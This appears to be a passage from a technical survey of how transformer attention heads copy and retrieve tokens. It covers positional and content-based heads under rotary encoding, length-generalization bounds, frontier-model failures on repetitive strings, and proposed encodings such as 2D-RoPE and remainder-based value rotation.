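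Before training, all heads scored high on both measures because their attention was nearly uniform. Accuracy reached its maximum only after the heads had become pure, scoring high on one measure and low on the other. The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task produced only symbolic ones.

The heads also emerged in a different order in the two tasks. In the number task, some symbolic heads appeared early, and the positional heads appeared one after another as the model learned to make one jump, then two, then three, then four. In the letter task, the model learned to make one, two, three and four jumps at almost the same time, when the last symbolic head emerged in the final layer.

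The attention patterns suggest why the number model learned in steps. For K T B R 3 1, the head in the first layer reads three places back from the 3 and copies T to that position. It also reads one place back from the 1, but that position holds only a number, so it copies nothing. In the second layer, the position of the 3 already holds T, so the position of the 1 can copy it. Each additional jump needs another positional head in a later layer. Once the answer reaches the last position, symbolic heads keep it there by making that position attend to itself.

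The rotation speeds fit this account. In the number model, the first four layers mainly used rotations of about 0.9 to 1 radian per token, and the last seven used rotations of about 0.005. No layer of the letter model used an average speed above 0.09. However, the timing results come from one trained model per task, so another run might produce the heads in a different order.

### Building the two operations with rotary encoding

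One jump of the number task is the operation that Urrutia and colleagues proved a single rotary layer can carry out. They proved the same for the letter task, again up to a chosen input length. Both constructions use one head with one rotation speed, $\theta$. The number head is the purely positional one with identical keys. If the last position $n$ holds the number $s$, position $j$ gets the score

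$$\cos\big((n - j - s)\,\theta\big)$$

This is highest at $j = n - s$, which is $s$ places back. The value matrix passes on letters and drops numbers, so the head copies nothing if the jump ends on a number. The keys and queries in the second layer of the trained model had a similar arrangement.

For the letter task, they placed the letters of the alphabet around a circle, separated by equal angles $\omega$. The first letter of a pair sets the direction of its key, and the second letter of the current pair sets the direction of the query. If these letters have the numbers $f_j$ and $g_n$ in the alphabet, the score is

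$$\cos\big((f_j - g_n)\,\omega + (n - j)\,\theta\big)$$

Without rotation ($\theta = 0$), a matching letter scores 1 at any distance, and every other letter scores less. With rotation, the score also changes with distance, so $\theta$ must be small enough that a distant match does not score like a different letter.

### Discrepancy and longer inputs

Softmax spreads attention over more tokens as any input grows, which affects both operations. To compare them, Urrutia and colleagues defined the discrepancy of a head as the difference between its highest and second-highest score, taking the largest such difference among inputs of a given length. When the discrepancy is close to zero, the head can hardly distinguish the right position from its closest competitor. They derived these upper bounds for the two constructed heads:

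$$\Delta_{\text{number}}(n) \le \min\left(1 - \cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right), \qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}}(n) \le 1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$$

The number head must give every position its own direction on the circle. In a long input, some wrong position will point in almost the same direction as the right one. Slowing the rotation does not solve this, because the right position's neighbors then score almost as high. The letter head needs only one direction per letter of the alphabet, so the number of directions does not grow with the length of the input.

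With an alphabet of eight letters and the speeds that Urrutia and colleagues took from the second layer of each trained model (0.8 and 0.0027), the bounds are:

| Input length | Number head | Letter head |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

At length 100, the letter head would have to multiply its scores by at least 18, and the number head by more than 1,000, to give the right position ten times the weight of the position with the next-highest weight.

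The trained models differed in the same direction. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the inputs by adding irrelevant tokens at the start, which left the path to the answer and all the jump distances unchanged. The letter model stayed above 90 percent accuracy up to a length of 850, about 50 times its training length, while the number model barely worked on longer inputs.

However, the bounds do not predict how far a model will generalize to longer sequences. The bound for the letter head reaches zero at a length of about 290, where the trained model still did well. The bound applies to a head with a single rotation speed, while the trained model combined many speeds and 12 layers.

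Urrutia and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on one-jump versions of the tasks. The prompts explained the rule and gave examples, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with the number task first and the letter task second.

| Tokens to search | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
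|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98%, 96% | 55%, 87% | 40%, 92% |
| 32 | 45%, 99% | 23%, 96% | 15%, 88% |
| 100 | 8%, 85% | 7%, 66% | 6%, 86% |
| 300 | 6%, 40% | 4%, 50% | 5%, 80% |

The selection of models favors this contrast. Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85 percent on the letter task at length 16, which excluded GPT 4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek v4 Pro, but they set no minimum for the number task. Two of the three remaining models got only about half of the shortest number problems right, so their low scores on longer inputs partly reflect trouble with the task itself. The longer number problems presumably also required longer jumps, which was not true of the trained model's problems. The fall in GPT 5.4's accuracy from 98 to 8 percent is the clearest evidence that length matters, since the model was equally good at both tasks on the shortest inputs.

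### From these tasks to copying

Both tasks differ from copying in that the model produces only one token, so it does not have to keep its place in a sequence. The number task also supplies the jump distance as a token, and the longer inputs given to the trained model used the same distances. Copying longer sources by position is harder in both respects, so the number task may understate the difficulty.

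The letter task leaves out the positional half of the induction circuit. In the pair RT, a single token holds both the letter to match and the letter to follow next. In a copy task, these are separate tokens that a previous-token head must first link. The length results for the letter task therefore apply at most to the second half of the circuit. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that both halves emerged together in a trained model, just as the loss fell.

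The scores can also be misleading in copy tasks, because swapping single tokens can change which token follows the one an induction head matches. Suppose the model has written T in a forward copy of K T B R, and an induction head gives B 85 percent of its attention. Swapping T and B in the source gives K B T R, where R follows T. The head's attention moves to position 4, outside the swap, and the weights at positions 2 and 3 go from (0.05, 0.85) to (0.05, 0.05). Both scores are then 0.75, although the head still searches by content. An experimenter could avoid this by moving T and B together, as Urrutia and colleagues did with whole sentences in Gemma. An anti-induction head would be easier to classify, because it attends to the matching token itself and would follow that token in any swap.

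### Which route training favors

The scores describe a head but do not explain why training produced it. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how the training data affect whether a head follows position or content. In their task, a special trigger token occurs twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens. At the second trigger, the model has to output the token that followed the first.

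Every training sequence has as many filler tokens before the first trigger as between the first answer and the second trigger. With three filler tokens in each place, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A model can search for the token after the first trigger, as an induction head does, or it can learn to read position 5 from position 9. In general, when the second trigger is at position $p$, the answer is at $(p+1)/2$, so both rules can reach perfect accuracy on the training data.

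The test sequences make the two gaps unequal. With one filler token before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. An induction head attends to the answer there, while a positional head still attends to position 5.

Kawata and colleagues proved that the choice depends on how varied the gaps are in training. If a gap of $\ell$ filler tokens has probability $q_\ell$, they measure this with the max-sum ratio:

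$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

A lower ratio $R$ means more varied data. $R$ is 1 if all sequences have the same gap, and about 0.27 if gaps of 3 to 8 are equally likely. With $N_{\text{trg}}$ possible trigger tokens, the model learns to search by content if $R$ is below a threshold proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. It fails on some test sequences with unequal gaps if $R$ is above a second threshold, also proportional to $1/N_{\text{trg}}$.

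The ratio compares the strength of the two rules after one step of training. Each gap strengthens a different positional link, such as the one from position 9 to position 5, so varied gaps spread the positional signal over many links. The rule "find the token after this trigger" is the same for every gap, so every sequence strengthens it. More trigger tokens have the opposite effect, because each trigger needs its own content link while all triggers share the positional ones. The division by $\ell$ comes from the uniform attention at the start of training, which gives each position less weight in a longer sequence.

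Longer gaps can therefore help more than a wider range of gaps. Using all gaps from 1 to 100 equally often gives a ratio of 0.19, while using the ten gaps from 10 to 19 gives 0.14. But longer sequences take more computation to process. Kawata and colleagues calculated that reaching a ratio of $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ takes the least computation when the gaps range from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$, with probabilities proportional to the gap.

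The proof assumes a simplified one-layer model with absolute positions. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one large step for the value matrix and one for the combined query and key matrix. The input at each position already includes the previous token, so training does not have to create a previous-token head.

Kawata and colleagues first tested the result on this simplified model, with 8,192 training examples and gaps between 3 and 15. Accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise as the range of training gaps widened, and more triggers required a wider range. Many errors were those a positional rule would produce, such as the token at position 5 in the example above.

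They then trained an ordinary three-layer transformer, whose input did not include the previous token, with a standard optimizer. It showed the same trend, but the change from one rule to the other was more gradual. Training stopped once accuracy on sequences like those in training exceeded 90 percent, so the experiment shows which rule the model learned early on. Longer training might have changed the rule.

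The corresponding change in a copy task would be to vary the length of the source, as Veitsman and colleagues did when they fine-tuned GPT-2. Those models relied on content-based circuits, which is consistent with the result. But the threshold does not transfer to copy tasks, because the theorem assumes that the set of triggers is small compared with the vocabulary, and in a copy task the model may have to search for any token.

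Kawata and colleagues left relative encodings to future work. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) finds that the distances a model has to cover in training affect which rotation speeds it uses, with a wider range favoring slower ones. Urrutia and colleagues associated slow rotations with symbolic heads. Varied source lengths might therefore also push models with rotary encoding towards content-based copying, but the link between these two findings is still a conjecture. Training the same model on copy tasks with progressively wider ranges of source length and comparing the scores of its heads would test it directly.

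## Copying repeated text in frontier models, 2026

A model that searches by content can copy reliably only if the tokens it matches on identify a single place in the source, and in ordinary text they often don't. Veitsman and colleagues saw this problem in 2025, when their models copied 50-character strings forward almost perfectly but copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens less reliably.

The paragraphs were randomized Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin used as placeholder text. They were probably not in the models' training data, and the models could not use meaning to predict the next word. The models copied passages from recent research papers without error, so they could follow the prompt.

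Veitsman and colleagues aligned each copy with its source to find where it went wrong, and marked every token as matching, inserted, deleted or substituted. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens follow it at different places in the paragraph. In K T B T R, for example, T is ambiguous because B follows it in one place and R in the other. In every model, almost all stretches of errors began at an ambiguous token. In some copies the model soon returned to the source text, while in others it kept inserting text and never recovered.

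An induction head would make this kind of error, but the result needs to be compared with a baseline of randomly placed errors. Lorem Ipsum uses a small set of words, so many of its tokens are ambiguous, and random errors would often begin at one too. The analysis also excluded copies that were much shorter or longer than the source, so it provides little evidence about models that stop much too early or much too late.

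### Binary strings and number lists

Wen and colleagues made the ambiguity far worse by using sources with only two symbols. In June 2026 they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on three kinds of source:

| Source | Content | Lengths | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive-Flip string | Two symbols, nested repeats | 128 to 4,095 symbols, in five bands | 50 per band |
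| Imbalanced string | 95% a, 5% b, in random order | The same five bands | 50 per band |
| Number list | A repeating signal, to rewrite as a Python list | 200, 300, 400 and 500 numbers | 50 per length |

A Recursive-Flip string grows by repeatedly joining two copies of itself with a random symbol in between. Starting from 0, it might become 010, then 0101010, then 0101010 0 0101010. If the next round put a 1 between two copies of this string, the block 0101010 would sometimes come before a 0 and sometimes before a 1, and a model would have to look back past the entire block to know which. The repeated blocks get longer as the string grows, so no fixed number of preceding symbols is enough to predict the next one.

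Imbalanced strings are hard because about 60 percent of their ten-letter stretches consist only of a's, and a model can't tell from such a stretch whether the next letter is a b.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the sources, even though the sources were far shorter than the models' context windows. A single wrong symbol counted as a failure. Accuracy fell as the sources grew longer, often to well below 50 percent. Wen and colleagues chose symbols that each model's tokenizer would treat as separate tokens, so uneven tokenization is an unlikely cause of the failures.

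The number lists test something slightly different because each signal repeats exactly after 2 to 10 numbers. A list of 500 therefore contains the same cycle at least 50 times. A model that matches on a whole cycle will find the right next number whichever repeat it lands on, so it can go wrong only by stopping too early or too late. Many of the wrong answers on these lists may therefore have been wrong only in length, but Wen and colleagues scored only whether the whole list was correct.

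They also directly varied the amount of repetition in tests of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters until the string had 1,000 letters, then flipped each letter with a probability between 2 and 30 percent. A block of $m$ letters stays intact with probability $(1-p)^m$, where $p$ is the flip probability.

With ten-letter blocks and 2 percent flips, about 82 percent of the blocks stay intact and the string has about 20 exceptions to its pattern. With 10 percent flips, only 35 percent stay intact and there are about 100 exceptions. All three models did worse on the more regular strings at all four block lengths, with 50 strings per setting. This is the study's clearest evidence that repetition itself causes errors, because the string length stayed the same.

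### What small models learn

Wen and colleagues then asked why a transformer would not simply count positions. Part of their answer is a proof that one layer cannot copy every short binary string, because a first-layer head cannot account for the length of the source. A 0 five places back gets the same attention score whether the source has length five, which makes it the correct token to copy, or length four, which does not.

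This argument is about which positions a single head can attend to. The theorem presumably concerns a simple layer, because a layer with one head for every distance could collect all of such a short input and compute the answer in a large feed-forward step.

Two layers are enough for sources up to a maximum length. In the two-layer RoPE construction, the size of the vectors stays fixed and the maximum length grows roughly as $\rho^2/\log\rho$, where $\rho$ limits the overall size of the parameters, so doubling $\rho$ allows sources nearly four times as long.

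Trained models did not learn this solution. Wen and colleagues first trained transformers on binary strings of up to 100 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. The models copied these perfectly but did poorly on imbalanced strings, as a model that matches local context would. Training on imbalanced strings largely fixed this, but with every standard encoding, the models then failed on source strings longer than those in training.

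Attention maps of Wen and colleagues' three-head RoPE model suggested that it copies by a mixture of counting and matching. In a failed copy of a 100-symbol string, the final head attended to the correct source position but also, at regular intervals, to wrong positions nearby. When sources exceeded the training length, attention to the markers became patchy and eventually stopped. Wen and colleagues concluded that the model's positional method works only at lengths it has seen, and that its matching method confuses similar stretches of text.

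This mixture would explain the effects of both length and repetition in the frontier models. But the maps come from a three-head model trained only on copying, and nobody removed either component to see which errors would result. The maps show that training can produce such a mixture, but they don't show whether GPT-5.5 contains one.

### Copying on a grid

The positional rule for forward copy is awkward because the distance back to the token to copy equals the length of the source. Wen and colleagues removed this dependence on length with an encoding they call 2D-RoPE, which gives each token two position numbers, a row and a column. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to 0.

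| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | K | T | B | R | line break |
| Row 1 | Output | : | K | T | B | R |

After writing T in column 3 of the second row, the model needs B, which is in column 3 of the first row. At the colon in column 1, it needs K, which is directly above. The answer is always one row up in the same column, even if an M is added to the source. With a different number of marker words, the answer would be a fixed number of columns to the side.

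Half of each query and key rotates with the row number and the other half with the column number, so a single head can learn to attend to the position one row up and a fixed number of columns away. Repeated tokens don't interfere because the head never compares tokens. Wen and colleagues proved that one layer is enough, again up to a maximum length that depends on the size of the parameters.

One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained from scratch on strings of up to 100 symbols, copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the training length. Models with 12 layers copied perfectly only up to 100 times the training length. The deeper models may have done worse because they had more ways to fit the training data, but the experiment does not test this.

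Wen and colleagues tested whether the advantage persists after ordinary pretraining by training language models on web text with either encoding and then fine-tuning them on imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table shows the percentage of imbalanced test strings that each model copied exactly.

| Parameters and training text | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
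| 350 million, 7 billion tokens | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730 million, 15 billion tokens | RoPE | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 730 million, 100 billion tokens | RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.4 billion, 28 billion tokens | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

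2D-RoPE did not seem to make the models much worse at other tasks. On a set of common-sense tests, the largest model scored 46.8 percent with 2D-RoPE and 45.9 percent with RoPE, while the smallest scored 40.4 percent with 2D-RoPE and 41.4 percent with RoPE. The results on Recursive-Flip strings are less certain because the paper reports them twice with conflicting numbers. The largest 2D-RoPE model's score at 4K is 92.6 percent in one table and 26.6 percent in another, apparently for the same settings.

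These fine-tuned models also did better than the frontier models, which had no such training. Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with RoPE, is a fairer comparison because Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same data. It still failed on longer and more repetitive strings.

The grid depends on a line break between source and copy. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage. Auto-2D-RoPE, a variant that learns from the text when to start a new row, still worked on longer sources.

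These tests did not cover sources with several lines, which should cause a different problem. Each token of the copy would still share a column with its original, but the number of rows between them would equal the number of lines in the source. The model would have to work out a distance that varies with the input, as in ordinary forward copy, but by counting lines instead of tokens.

### Long runs of one letter

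The most repetitive text to copy is a single letter repeated. In a run of b's, the next letter is always b, so the model only has to stop at the right length. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared such runs with random strings of lowercase letters and with strings made of one-letter blocks averaging about 100 letters. The tests used 50 strings of each kind at lengths of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000.

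The models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested at two levels of reasoning. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on long repetitive ones. Some copies continued far past the end of the source, and others stopped early. Qwen3.5 made both mistakes on runs of 300 letters.

Qwen3.5 also returned nothing for 69 of its 250 one-letter runs and 43 of its 250 block strings, but it never did so for random strings. An empty answer is a failure to copy, but it is probably not a miscount. The model may have treated the input as an error or as noise, so its accuracy on repetitive strings reflects at least two kinds of failure.

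The models also receive these runs as multi-letter tokens rather than single letters. One of OpenAI's tokenizers turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb". The model therefore must output the right number of identical tokens and, for most lengths, a different token for the remainder.

### How rounding can hide the length of a run

In the forward copy of a run of b's, attention retrieves the same letter from every position in the run, so shifting weight from one b to another doesn't change the head's output. The length of the run can still affect the weight that other tokens receive. If a head attends equally to a marker and to $k$ b's, the marker gets a weight of $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks a little with each additional b.

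But computers store these numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. A program that adds ones one at a time in this format never gets past 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. A head that computed its softmax sum this way would give the marker the same weight after 300 b's as after 400.

Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a program repeatedly adds a number $u$ and rounds,

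$$S_{k+1} = \mathrm{round}(S_k + u),$$

the sum stops changing after at most $2^p$ additions, where $p$ is the number of bits. From then on, all further positions in the run have the same state. The next layer again adds up identical terms, so its sums get stuck too. After the last layer, another b no longer changes the model's prediction.

If the model has passed this point and correctly writes the last b of a run, its next prediction is the same as it was before that b, so it writes another b and continues until its context window is full. Wider layers do not prevent this. This behavior matches the overruns in frontier models, but not the copies that stop early.

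The proof covers models with no positional encoding and some versions of ALiBi, including one that computes each distance penalty by adding to the previous one, because that sum also stops changing. It does not cover RoPE, which most leading models use. It also assumes that the program adds the terms from left to right and rounds after each addition. Guo and colleagues note that exact sums would preserve information about length, and they leave open the question of other ways of adding.

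The guaranteed limit is also high. With 16 bits, $2^p$ is 65,536 for each layer, while frontier models failed on runs of a few hundred letters. Sums can stop changing much earlier, as in the bfloat16 example, but the theorem does not show that this happens in these models.

To see what happens in practice, Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on a mixture of random and repetitive strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near the maximum training length, the average accuracy over three runs was:

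| Encoding | Random | One-letter blocks | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal absolute positions | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Jelassi and colleagues used Hard-ALiBi to copy strings of random letters far longer than those in training. Here, it copied random strings perfectly but failed on most strings of one-letter blocks. RoPE did best on one-letter runs, but its results varied widely across three training runs. The theorem cannot explain the failures with RoPE and sinusoidal positions, because neither encoding meets its assumptions.

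### Storing distance as remainders

RoPE rotates the queries and keys, which changes how much attention a token gets. Guo and colleagues propose rotating the values instead. A head that puts all its attention on one marker then still returns a different vector at every distance, so its output encodes how far away the marker is.

In this design, the first layer attends to the latest marker, which is the start marker while the model reads the source and the copy marker while it writes. Each head rotates its value through a full circle every $q$ positions, so it stores only the remainder when the distance to the marker is divided by $q$. Each head uses a different prime for $q$, so by the Chinese Remainder Theorem the remainders together identify any distance less than the product of the primes.

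Suppose the model has written 23 letters. The offset to the copy marker is then 23, and the next letter to copy is number 24 in the source:

| Divisor | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 23, at the current position | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Remainder of 24, at the source position to read | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

The second layer turns each of the four vectors one step further and looks for the source position with the same set of remainders. If $\delta_j$ is the distance of position $j$ from its marker and $\delta_t$ that of the current position, the score before scaling is

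$$\sum_{q} \left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(\delta_j - \delta_t - 1)}{q}\right) - 1\right]$$

Source letter 24 scores 0, and letter 23 scores about −1.34. Letters much farther away can score closer to 0. Letter 1,949 scores about −0.11 because it has the same remainders as letter 24 for 5, 7 and 11, and its remainder for 13 differs by only one. The model therefore has to multiply the scores by a large number before softmax can separate the two letters. The same rule also finds the end of the source. If the source has only 23 letters, position 24 holds the end marker, and the model stops when it reads that marker.

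The remainders repeat after $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5{,}005$ positions. Letters 24 and 5,029 therefore have identical remainders, and the second layer cannot distinguish them. Adding 17 raises the limit to 85,085 positions, and using the seven smallest primes raises it to 510,510. In the general construction, two layers are enough for any chosen maximum length, but the number of heads grows slowly with that length.

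Guo and colleagues trained two-layer models with these four primes on strings of up to 2,000 letters. All three models copied random strings, one-letter blocks and one-letter runs perfectly at every tested length up to 2,000. From 2,008 to 5,000 letters, average accuracy was 98.0 percent on random strings, 99.6 percent on blocks and 99.8 percent on runs. At 5,008, the first tested length beyond 5,005, accuracy fell to 0.35 percent on random strings and 25 percent on blocks.

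In a source of 5,008 random letters, only a few positions share their remainders with another, but one wrong letter makes the whole copy wrong. When the source repeats a single letter, confusing two such positions usually does no harm because both hold the same letter. The exception is the end marker, which is 5,009 places from the start marker and has the same remainders as letter 4, so the model might stop after three letters. Accuracy on repeated-letter sources of this length was 73, 91 and 3 percent in the three training runs.

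The collapse just past 5,005 is better evidence of a mechanism than an attention map is, because the point where it should happen can be predicted from the model's design. The evidence would be stronger still if the same model were trained with other primes and the limit moved with their product.

The comparison with the standard encodings is less even because the models had different stopping rules. Guo and colleagues trained the new models until their loss was very low or they reached a maximum number of updates, but began winding down training for the others once their loss stopped improving after update 50,000. The loss of one new model barely changed for about 40,000 updates and then dropped sharply. A standard model with a longer plateau would have stopped training before its loss dropped.

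### What wrong copies can reveal

Both studies of frontier models use only the models' output, and several mechanisms could produce the same wrong copy. A model might match the last few tokens against the source and continue from the wrong repeat. It might instead match them against its own output and continue the pattern there, hardly using the source. Or it might track its position and miscount. Any of the three could produce too many b's when the model copies a long run of them.

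Other errors may have nothing to do with retrieval. Training often discourages models from repeating themselves endlessly, which could make them stop too early when copying repeated text. Wen and colleagues turned off written reasoning in DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus and set it to low in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results mostly describe direct copying. They ran the tests in mid-June 2026, and later models may do better.

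Where a copy resumes after an error would be more informative than its accuracy. If the model has jumped to another repeat, it should continue correctly from there, so its output skips or duplicates a whole stretch of the source. If it has lost count by one, its output should be off by a single token. The alignment method that Veitsman and colleagues used on Lorem Ipsum could distinguish these errors in frontier models, provided the source has enough irregularities to show which part the model is copying, which a run of one letter does not.

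### Would the remedies work in reverse?

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report a test of reverse copy, so performance on it has to be inferred from the designs. A run of one repeated letter is the same in reverse, so any model that fails to stop when copying it forward should also fail to stop in reverse, and the rounding proof applies without change.

For other sources, the grid seems to make positional reversal harder. With K T B R in columns 1 to 4 as above, the model predicts output token $k$ from column $k$, but the answer is in column $N+1-k$. The offsets are therefore $N+1-2k$, or 3, 1, −1 and −3. Relative attention failed at these distances in Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's recurrent networks. With ordinary position numbers, the reverse offsets are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, whatever the source length. The grid makes them depend on the source length, while removing that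 dependence from forward copy.

Counting the columns down after the line break, instead of restarting at 0, would fix this by giving each output token the same column as its original, as in the shared numbering of Cho and colleagues. But a fixed rule based on line breaks can't switch between restarting and counting down to suit the task the user wants. Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns how the columns change, might be able to if it were trained on both tasks.

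Remainders suit reversal better, but they need an extra step. After $k$ tokens of a reverse copy, the next one is source token $N-k$, so the model has to know $N$ and subtract. It can do this separately for each prime. With a source of 40 tokens and 23 already written, it needs token 17:

| Divisor | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 40, the source length | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Remainder of 23, the tokens written | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
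| Difference, plus the divisor if negative | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Remainder of 17 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The model can get the source length from the distance between the start marker and the copy marker. Forward copy only adds one, so the two-layer design has no step that combines this length with the number of tokens written. A model for reversal would probably need another layer or a feed-forward step to do the subtraction, much as the RASP program for reversal needs the length before it can compute the mirrored index. The model could also use the difference to determine when to stop, because after all 40 tokens are written it is 0, the position of the start marker.
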